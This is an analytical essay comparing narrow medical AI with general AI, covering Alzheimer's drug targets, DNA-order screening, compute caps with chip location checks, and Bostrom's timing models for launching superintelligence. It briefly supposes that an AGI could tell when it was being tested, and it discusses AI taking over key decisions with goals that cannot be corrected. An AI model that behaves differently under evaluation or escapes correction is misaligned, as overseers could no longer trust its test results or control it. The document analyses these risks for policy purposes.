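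It is easier to check how developers trained a model than what it can do. Aguirre proposes chips that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used in a training run. An inspector could then confirm that a protein model was trained only on protein data. But the proof would not show how capable a broadly trained medical model was, and such models are the most likely to help with difficult diseases.

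### A drug for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is a hard test for dedicated AI. Cummings and colleagues counted 244 compounds in clinical trials between 2002 and 2012, and regulators approved one of them. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what a drug should target.

For decades, Alzheimer's researchers concentrated on amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up between brain cells. They had good reason, because people who inherit mutations that increase amyloid develop the disease early. Yet verubecestat, a drug that reduced amyloid production, left patients slightly worse off than a placebo did. Lecanemab, which clears amyloid from the brain, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months but didn't stop it. Amyloid is probably part of the cause, but researchers still disagree about the roles of inflammation, blood vessels and a protein called tau.

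A specialised model can rank genes by how strongly they are linked to Alzheimer's disease, and a current general-purpose model can search the literature for neglected ideas. Choosing well among these leads also requires weighing genetics against brain scans and failed trials, identifying the assumptions each explanation depends on, and planning experiments to distinguish between the explanations. Greater general ability would probably help most at this step. However, very capable researchers have argued about amyloid for more than 30 years, and trials in patients did more to settle the question than further argument. Nobody can take repeated samples from a living patient's brain, so AGI would face the same gap in the data.

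Once researchers have a target, specialised models should be enough to design the drug. The drug has to bind to the target, avoid harming other organs, and cross the blood-brain barrier. These are separate prediction problems, and chemists can test the predictions.

Animal tests of Alzheimer's drugs are harder, because mice don't naturally get the disease. Researchers give them human mutations, but many drugs that helped those mice didn't help people. Today's general-purpose models can plan the experiments and analyse the results. A more general system might invent a better stand-in for an ageing human brain, though researchers would still need results from patients to know whether it was.

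Dedicated tools already work fairly well for recruiting patients to Alzheimer's trials. Blood tests for an altered form of tau can help to identify people with the disease, and specialised models can read their brain scans. It is less clear what the trials should measure. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, had improved some markers of Alzheimer's in two large trials without slowing the disease. Researchers relying on a model that predicted those markers perfectly would therefore have chosen a drug that didn't work.

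During the trial, general-purpose models can match patients to hospitals, draft documents and look for early signs of side effects. None of this needs AGI, and doctors must still wait about 18 months to see whether patients decline more slowly. A prevention trial could take far longer, since changes in the brain begin 15 to 20 years before symptoms.

An invented example shows how much AGI might help by choosing better targets. Suppose a drug programme on the dedicated route has a 5% chance of having picked the right target, and AGI would raise this to 15%. With ten programmes, the chance that at least one has the right target is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) on the dedicated route and 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰) with AGI. The dedicated route would need 32 programmes to reach 80%. If finding out whether a target is right costs $100 million, the 22 extra programmes would cost $2.2 billion, about what the four big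 technology companies invest in a day.

More funding can therefore partly substitute for better judgement, if the programmes it pays for try different ideas. The programmes would also need thousands more volunteers, and Alzheimer's trials already struggle to recruit enough.

### Javorsky's plan for data, trials and incentives

Missing measurements are a recurring obstacle in the Alzheimer's example. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), AI can't make sense of cancer treatment without shared standards and pooled data, so these have to come before powerful algorithms. Javorsky's more detailed plan, in AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, is to fund the specialised tools that already help, expand promising areas such as early detection, and remove ten obstacles that limit what any AI can do.

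Several of her proposals concern data. She wants long-term measurements of healthy people of different ages and backgrounds, so that researchers can tell disease from normal variation. A national collection would link cancer patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. Scientists with federal funding would have to keep electronic notebooks, which would preserve records of the failed experiments that journals rarely publish. She also suggests selling naming rights to large datasets to persuade people to pay for them.

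She calls finding good surrogate endpoints the most valuable technical problem in medicine, but admits that confirming one will take at least a full cycle of the disease. That might be a couple of years for a fast cancer and nearly two decades for preventing Alzheimer's, which is a good reason to start collecting the data now, whichever route is taken.

Her plan for trials would use biological markers to find the patients a drug is likely to help. Suppose a drug works in only 30% of patients. The average effect in a trial of all patients is then 0.3 times the effect in responders, so the trial needs about 1 ÷ 0.3² = 11 times as many people. If a trial of responders needs 100 patients, a trial of everyone needs about 1,100. Researchers would have to test around 333 people to find 100 responders, but that is usually much cheaper than treating 1,100. They have to know the right marker in advance,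 though, and finding it is a task suited to dedicated AI with good data.

Javorsky also wants regulators to approve some drugs conditionally on early signs of benefit, then withdraw them quickly if larger trials fail. She concedes that weak enforcement of those later trials has already damaged public trust. She would change what companies develop by having insurers pay for lasting remission rather than for each dose, and by having a non-profit company take on drugs that can't make money. She also expects some gains from cheaper manufacturing, and thinks making CAR-T therapy from donors' cells could cut its cost from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000, so the same budget could treat at least 25 times as many patients.

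The weakest part of the plan is its politics. Javorsky thinks the near-collapse of American healthcare makes this a rare chance for reform, but a crisis can also leave hospitals with no money or staff for trials. Still, a government could adopt many of the proposals separately, and a better cancer database would be useful even if every other reform failed.

### When narrow models are dangerous

Dedicated biological AI has its own dangers, because a model that designs useful proteins may also be able to design harmful ones. Aguirre generally treats narrowness as a safeguard, but he would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

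In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. The developers had excluded viruses that infect people from the training data, which suggests they took the potential for misuse seriously.

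Many companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences, which is an important safeguard. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that some screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. They warned the programs' makers before publishing. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

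That repair is good but leaves a gap, and the makers will have to keep updating the programs as design models improve. Screening has also been largely voluntary, so a careless company can accept an order that a careful one turned down. Biosecurity researchers have proposed laws requiring every supplier to screen both orders and customers. They also want developers to limit access to the riskiest models and data. Wittmann and colleagues limited access to their own results by sharing the sensitive details only with approved researchers.

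Restrictions are hard to add to a model after its release. Aguirre warns that anyone who can download and retrain a model can probably remove its safety measures. Restricting access tightly would protect the public better, but it would also slow legitimate vaccine researchers, especially at small institutions.

The dedicated route still carries risk. A narrow model won't seek power for itself, but a person could use one to help start a pandemic. Such dangers don't favour the general route, because AGI could use the same biological models and might help people who couldn't use them alone.

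### Holding general AI near its present level

A middle course would be to keep today's general-purpose models and use them in medicine, but stop companies from building much stronger ones. This approach has a lot of merit because researchers have barely begun to combine existing models with good data and specialised tools. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that the models of a few years ago could already support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

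Cures would still take longer without AGI, which Aguirre calls "a real cost". He says that almost everyone will still get the benefits if people wait until they can build AGI safely. That is too optimistic, since many people who are ill or old now would die during a long wait. He argues more convincingly that new treatments would be of little use after a war or a social collapse.

The practical problem is how to freeze AI at its present level. Aguirre proposes capping the training and other computing behind a model's output at 10²⁷ calculations, and limiting how fast models run. No model had used that much computing when he wrote in March 2025. Developers have kept increasing the size of training runs, so a government that wanted a freeze now would have to choose a new cap.

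It would also have to keep lowering it. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, while its price fell by about 30% a year. If both trends applied to general models for five years, developers would need 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 times less computing, at 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the price. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about

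$1 billion × 0.17 ÷ 98 ≈ $1.7 million

Many universities could afford that. A cap might slow progress, because researchers test new methods in large experiments. Still, Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may eventually stop working.

He proposes that national governments do the enforcing, starting with an agreement between the United States and China. They could work through a few suppliers, since one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could require chips that run only with a renewable licence and allow their location to be checked. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres away.

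This would work much better for new chips than for chips already in data centres, and it couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded. It also needs two rival governments to give up a possible military advantage and trust each other's inspections. Bostrom also lists several ways a pause could go wrong.

A medical exception would make enforcement even harder. Governments could safely exempt protein models and mammogram readers, which are easy to recognise. The most tempting exemption would be for a stronger general model that a company promised to use only for choosing drug targets. Regulators would do better to refuse it and fund more drug programmes instead, at least until someone can show that such a model would stay within medicine.

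## How much risk of extinction would faster cures justify?

If a stronger general system would cure diseases sooner, holding it back means that some people die whom it could have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how high a probability of catastrophe people should accept to prevent those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could kill them. Without the operation, the disease will kill them before long. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

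Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. He doesn't claim this is the whole of ethics, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Where the 97% comes from

Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L1 the number they would have left if it went well. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, people can expect (1 − p) × L1 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

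p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he assumes medicine permanently gives everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average, and the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

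A better quality of life would also raise the limit. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the 60 years would count as 120, and the limit would rise from 33% to 67%. The improvement might come from wealth or leisure as much as from medicine.

The algebra is right, but it only compares averages. Bostrom notes in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would pass the test, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that as health policy. The model also gives life after a launch a positive value, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but would be better off dead.

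In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes that this "becomes plausible", which is the most the model can support.

### Comparing it with the dedicated route

The basic formula compares superintelligence with medicine as it is. Someone who favours the dedicated route expects medicine to improve without AGI, so the fair comparison replaces L0 with Ld, the years people would have left on the dedicated route:

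p < 1 − Ld/L1

The table gives the limit for several values. For someone aged 30, the middle row corresponds roughly to the 150-year lifespan in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

| Years left with superintelligence (L1) | Medicine stays as it is (40 years) | Dedicated route gives 50 years | Dedicated route gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 120 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

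In the top row, ten extra years from dedicated medical AI halve the acceptable risk, and twenty reduce it to zero. In the bottom row, the extra years make almost no difference. So the argument for accepting a very high risk depends on ending ageing, not just curing diseases.

Adult death rates double about every eight years of age. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, people would die about eight years later than they do now. To gain 20 years, it would have to cut the rate at every age by a factor of 2^(20/8), or 5.7, which means preventing 82% of the deaths at each age. To raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, it would have to stop death rates from rising with age.

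Curing a single disease gains even less. In a 1990 paper in *Science*, the demographers Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy at birth. The gain is small, even though cancer is common, because most people who get it are old and would soon face another disease. If a fifth of people die of cancer, and each would otherwise have lived another 15 years, the average gain is 0.2 × 15 = 3 years. Eliminating heart and circulatory disease and diabetes as well would bring the total to about 15 years.

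A gain of three years on 40 would justify a catastrophe probability of at most 1 − 40/43, or 7%. If dedicated medical AI could deliver half that gain, the limit would fall to 1 − 41.5/43, or 3.5%. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10%. Anyone who accepts that figure would need to expect much more from AGI than a cure for cancer to justify it, at least in terms of life expectancy.

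These averages don't show how much a cure matters to people who have the disease. A cure might give a 45-year-old with a fatal cancer another 35 years. But the launch would put everyone at risk, including the large majority who would never have had cancer.

### What changes when the future counts for less

The bottom row of the table treats a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom tries rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. With constant hazards, the discounted value of the life ahead is 1 ÷ (hazard + discount rate). At 3%, the 40 years are worth

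1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years

and the 1,400 years are worth

1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 years

The limit is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, less than half of the original 97%.

Bostrom makes two further changes that partly offset each other. He assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and he lets extra years lose value as they add up, since ten more years probably mean more to someone who would otherwise die at 30 than to someone who would otherwise die at 1,390. To model this declining value, he raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics.

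Applying his formulas to both alternatives gives the following limits for an immediate launch if the only other choice is never to launch. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Limit if medicine stays as it is (40 years) | Limit if the dedicated route gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 34% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | 67% |
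| Extra years lose value | 61% | 56% |

The dedicated route again makes a noticeable difference when the far future is given less weight. All these limits on acceptable extinction risk are far above most experts' estimates of the actual risk, so Bostrom's basic conclusion still holds if superintelligence can end ageing.

The last adjustment may be too weak. Someone who valued years as the 0.74 power implies would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 2.6 times the years they have left. For a person with 40 years left, that means an even chance of dying now or living 102 more years. Some people might take that bet, but most probably would not. Health economists also measured these preferences for ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of many centuries.

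### How long to wait for safer AI

A more realistic alternative to never launching is to wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage of its current value each year, while people keep dying at the old rate. This table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
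|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research lead to short delays. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths for little benefit. If it achieves a lot every year, the necessary work is soon finished. The longest delays come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress.

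A 3% discount rate lengthens most of these delays because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries at stake but not the danger of dying soon. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. It falls back to zero if life after the launch is twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if extra years also lose value. Because small changes in preferences change the best delay so much, a government can't use it to decide when to act.

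In this model, with all three adjustments and progress of 10% a year, even waiting until the best launch date leaves about a one in five chance of killing everyone. The risk at launch is 20.6% if it starts at 50%, and 21.6% if it starts at 99%.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real thing, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress that soon fades. In his main scenarios, the catastrophe probability falls at these rates:

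1. 5% or 10% a year until AGI is ready
2. 70% a year for the next 0.3 years
3. 25% a year for one more year
4. 5% or 10% a year for five years
5. 2% a year after that

The two fast stages last 1.3 years in total. They would multiply the risk by 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.52, so a risk of 20% would fall to a little over 10%.

The best pauses therefore tend to be short. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause once AGI is ready is about nine months for a risk today of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and 2.2 years for 80%. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the five years before AGI, it is often best to skip them entirely and reach the productive stage sooner. He describes this strategy of hurrying to AGI and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% risk, the launch then comes 3.7 years earlier than by default,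 even after a pause of 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, but nobody has measured the rates assumed for it. If AGI were harder to study than today's models, for example because it could tell when someone was testing it, the years of research lost by hurrying might have been worth more than the pause. Hurrying would also leave less time to build the institutions needed to enforce the pause.

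In another version, nobody knows the risk at the start, and researchers test the system as they improve it. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test only 20% of the time. In the scenario with AGI five years away, even these weak tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. But Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

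### A medical breakthrough would make waiting cheaper

Bostrom concedes that if a medical breakthrough came without AGI, especially an effective treatment for ageing, the best launch date for AGI "could be pushed out considerably". This matters greatly for the dedicated route because he accepts that AI short of AGI could produce such a breakthrough, as could specialised uses of AGI that don't require its full release.

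In his example, people confidently expect a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then bring about as much decline as waiting 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years does now. Most people alive today could expect to live to see the AI launched, after 50 years of safety research. People could decide to wait before the breakthrough arrives, as long as they are confident it is coming.

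The effect is smaller in his tables. If the mortality hazard dropped to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI was ready, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a risk of 50%, and from about nine months to 1.3 years for a risk of 20%. These pauses are short largely because he discounts at 3%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause for a risk of 80% rises to 22 years.

He expects no such help soon, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks that AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise the death rate, through new weapons or war, than to lower it quickly. This seems right for the next few years. But he tests the effect of a breakthrough without estimating how likely one is, so the paper can't show how much money should go into dedicated medical AI to make waiting for AGI less harmful. Long trials would also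 delay AGI's cures, although his basic model assumes those cures arrive on the day AGI is launched.

### The price of one year's delay

Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. Yet in his models, everyone faces a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times as high.

He assumes a constant 2.5% annual risk of death so that people live another 40 years on average. The actual risk is low for the young and high for the old, and most people now alive are fairly young. The 40-year average suits a choice between launching now and never launching. For a delay of a few years, the number of people who die during those years matters much more, and the 2.5% rate overstates it.

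A simple rule shows how much this matters. Let m be the mortality hazard. Ignoring the years people live before the launch, one more year of waiting pays if the catastrophe probability falls during that year by more than

m × (1 − p)

The death rate is multiplied by 1 − p because people who die while waiting lose only a chance of being saved. At a risk of 20% and the actual death rate of 0.76%, the required fall is 0.76% × 0.8, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. With a hazard of 2.5%, it is 2 points a year.

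The formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's first appendix implies a slightly more exact rule, that waiting is worthwhile while the yearly fall exceeds m × (1 − p) − m1, where m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. Subtracting m1 accounts for the years lived before the launch, but it lowers the required fall by only 0.07 points. None of the appendices covers the gap between the two death rates. Their standard rate is 1 in 40, with variations of 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,400.

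Putting 0.76% into his own formula gives noticeably longer delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5%: hazard 2.5% | Starting risk 5%: hazard 0.76% | Starting risk 20%: hazard 2.5% | Starting risk 20%: hazard 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
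| 90% | 8 months | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11-year estimate is slightly too long, because people now alive would age while they waited and their death rate would rise. The correction still lengthens the delay from eight months to about a decade, assuming a risk and a rate of progress that many researchers would find reasonable. It doesn't justify waiting if safety research is making no progress.

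The reduction in risk needed to justify delay also depends on how much AGI would achieve. If it extended the 40 years only to 60, the required reduction at a risk of 20% would shrink from about 1.9 percentage points to 0.3, even with the 2.5% hazard, so people who expect modest cures from AGI have little reason to hurry.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei himself asked for a slowdown that would add a year or two. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI, an Indian news agency.

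About 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, and every cure from AGI would come two years later. So 124 million is a reasonable upper estimate of how many lives the delay would lose, assuming that AGI would eventually prevent nearly all deaths.

At a starting risk of 20%, the two-year delay would be worth it if it brought the risk below about 18.8%, or below 15.9% with the 2.5% hazard. Safety progress of 5% a year would lower the risk to 18%, which is enough in the first case but not the second. If the delay came after AGI was ready and Bostrom's burst of progress happened, the risk would fall to about 10%, well below both thresholds.

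Amodei's request therefore looks reasonable on the person-affecting view, even if AGI would bring large benefits. It would be a mistake only if the extra time barely improved safety or the starting risk were already very small. At a starting risk of 0.5%, for example, even eliminating the risk would not justify a one-year delay at the actual death rate.

### Fourteen ways a pause can go wrong

So far the only cost of waiting has been the deaths during the wait. Bostrom adds a list of ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do damage:

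- People pause too early, find it pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Governments write bad rules that create paperwork and slow useful applications without making AI safer.
- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work into the military.
- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warnings lose credibility.
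- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and makes countries compete harder.
- Countries cheat on an international agreement, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
- The economy falls into recession, and people become more pessimistic and hostile to one another.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.
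- Enforcement requires a powerful system of control, which pushes society towards totalitarianism.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends, or becomes cheap enough to run on home computers.
- Some campaigners turn to extremism or violence, and polarised politics makes sensible policy impossible.
- AI companies close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.
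- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and some could happen without a pause. Countries already compete over AI, for instance. The list still matters because the gains from a short delay can be small. Suppose a one-year pause has a 10% chance of backfiring, which would add 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The expected increase is 1 point, while the year's deaths are equivalent to an increase of 0.6 points at a risk of 20%. The pause would have to make AI safer by 1.6 points to be worthwhile.

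Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. A delay of a year or two would need agreement between companies or governments, which risks cheating, military exemptions and a pause that becomes permanent. He thinks a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs might avoid some of these dangers.

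### What economists' models add

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year of use. Society can stop using it whenever it likes and keep the wealth it has gained. It should continue as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

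where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones starts with a multiple of 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less, so the multiple rises. With these numbers, society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on a debatable assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, the multiple takes 40 years to reach 10. By then, consumption is 55 times as high and society has run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

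The acceptable risk is much higher if AI lengthens lives as well as raising growth. Suppose AI carries a one-time extinction risk at the start, raises growth from 2% to 10% for good, and does nothing for health. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2 and a discount rate of 1%, the acceptable risk is about 5%. If AI also halves the mortality hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to about 29%. Most of that comes from the longer lives alone, because the hazard and the discount rate together fall from 2% to 1.5%, and 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%. Longer lives justify more risk than wealth does because extra wealth has diminishing returns, while people who take a risk to live longer are trading years of life for years of life, as in Bostrom's model. His limits are higher mainly because he assumes a much greater fall in mortality.

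Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and they suppose that output could then grow at about the 20–30% a year at which computing power has grown. They work out the catastrophe probability from four others: that such AI arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions (p2), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p3), and that goals which were good at first later go wrong and can't be corrected (p4). The total is

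p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such figures only as illustrations, since nobody has asked experts for each probability separately. The last term adds the danger, left out of one-off models, that AI could seem safe for years and still end in disaster.

They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result holds for realistic levels of risk aversion and can reverse only if well-being grows without limit as people get richer.

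That condition matters in Jones's calculations. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Infinite wealth would therefore justify an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, even if people would otherwise never get richer.

Growiec and Prettner's basic welfare formula includes the chance that humanity survives but not the death rate of individuals, so a cure for ageing would count only through its effect on consumption. This largely explains why they can reject risks that Bostrom would accept. Their paper is a good answer to people who would risk extinction for economic growth, but not really to those who would risk it to avoid dying.

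Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) goes further in the same direction. As Bostrom summarises it, the model weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. The rule for waiting is the same as before, except that m is now humanity's yearly risk of destruction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, of which about 10 percentage points come from AI. The remaining risk is a little under 0.1% a year.

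At a catastrophe probability of 20%, waiting another year would then be worthwhile if it lowered that probability by as little as about 0.07 percentage points. That is roughly a ninth of the reduction needed at the actual death rate, and less than a twenty-fifth of the reduction needed at Bostrom's hazard rate. Binder's calculation doesn't count the deaths of 62 million people a year, provided that others live on after them.

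## Whose interests should decide the trade-off?

Better estimates of the risk wouldn't settle the difference between Binder's rule and Bostrom's, because it is about who counts.

### One percentage point for ten years

Suppose a government could lower the probability of human extinction from 10% to 9% by delaying AGI and its cures for ten years.

On the person-affecting view, the ten-year delay would do more harm than good if AGI would prevent nearly all deaths. About 620 million people would die during the delay, more than seven times the 82 million (one per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people) it could be expected to save. If more modest cures would have given each of the 620 million another five years, the losses and gains would be nearly equal. The delay would lose 3.1 billion years of life, and saving 82 million people with 40 years left would gain about 3.3 billion.

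On the impersonal view, the same delay is worth accepting if it makes extinction less likely. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) argues that every year of delay in settling other parts of the universe is an enormous loss, because some people who could have lived good lives will never exist. But extinction would mean that none of them ever exist, so he concludes that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible, not as fast as possible. By his estimate, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time, and a ten-year delay would lose only a millionth as much.

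Bostrom also thought in 2003 that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of this conclusion. His 2026 calculations suggest that the modification is large, since they often favour a launch within a few years.

One advocate of faster AI, writing online, rejects the impersonal argument. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Experts can't agree what a housing policy will do over 20 years, he argues, so nobody can claim to know what an AI policy will do over a billion. He also thinks Bostrom's argument suits asteroids better than AI, because an asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AI that killed everyone could build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. That would be a disaster for the people alive then, but the far future might still be full of thinking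 beings.

People often reply that AI might not be conscious, in which case nobody would enjoy that civilisation. The advocate sees no reason why only biological brains should have moral worth. He adds that a delay matters in the long run only if it changes the future permanently, rather than just postponing a world run by AI.

His point about replacement is weaker than it looks. Giving even odds that an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one only halves the stakes, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still justify a delay of 5 million years. His point about prediction is stronger, but reducing 10 million years to ten would require giving the far future about a millionth of the weight that Bostrom gave it. Many people think the impersonal method is flawed because it lets a very remote possibility outweigh any number of deaths today.

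Other replies accept that living people should come first but deny that this favours speed, because living people could also lose their jobs to AI, or their freedom to whoever controls it. One commenter suggested speeding up systems like AlphaFold while slowing down language models. The advocate answered that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, and that medicine needs a whole economy behind it. For example, more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on an industry that makes liquid helium. This is a good reason to doubt that medical AI alone could end ageing, though AGI would also need time to build new industries.

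### The old, the sick and the poor

Living people don't all have the same interest in speed. The table applies the earlier rule for a one-year delay to four people. It assumes that the probability of catastrophe is 20% and that AGI would cure each person on the day it launched.

| Person | Chance of dying this year | Fall in catastrophe probability that would justify a year's wait |
|---|---|---|
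| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Average person worldwide | 0.76% | 0.6 points |
| 80-year-old in a rich country | about 5% | 4 points |
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | 40 points |

For the patient in the last row, no amount of safety research could justify waiting, because even eliminating the risk would gain only 20 points. The 20-year-old should wait for almost any improvement in safety.

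But this patient is also the least likely to live long enough to benefit. If AGI launched today and its first drugs took seven and a half years to reach patients, someone with a 50% chance of dying each year would have about a one in 180 chance of living that long. Unless AGI found a new use for an existing drug, launching it a year earlier would do almost nothing for this patient. People who are ill or old enough to need a cure soon, but likely to live until the trials finish, have the most to gain from an earlier launch.

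Poor people may also gain from an earlier launch. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people with hard lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. They also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear.

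This assumes the cures reach them. Suppose AGI could give people 60 more years of life instead of 40, but a poor person had only an even chance of getting the treatment. That person could expect 50 years on average, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 33% to 20%. Bostrom's models give everyone the longer life, and he leaves others to study which countries would benefit most.

The people who decide when to launch AGI have interests too. Bostrom worries that if they are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may find its own reasons to wait, and AGI may never be launched. He also notes that some people may want AGI early for profit or glory. That worry seems more pressing now, since the heads of AI companies have far more control over the date than hospital patients do.

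### Should the worst off count for more?

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose delaying the launch by a year gives a healthy young person 12 units of well-being and takes 10 from a sick old person. The delay is worthwhile if both people's interests count equally, but not if the old person's count one and a half times as much, because the loss then counts as 15. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.

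Bostrom's argument depends on whether old people are worse off. They have fewer years left, but they have already lived more. Bostrom doesn't think the years someone has already lived should count against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived less.

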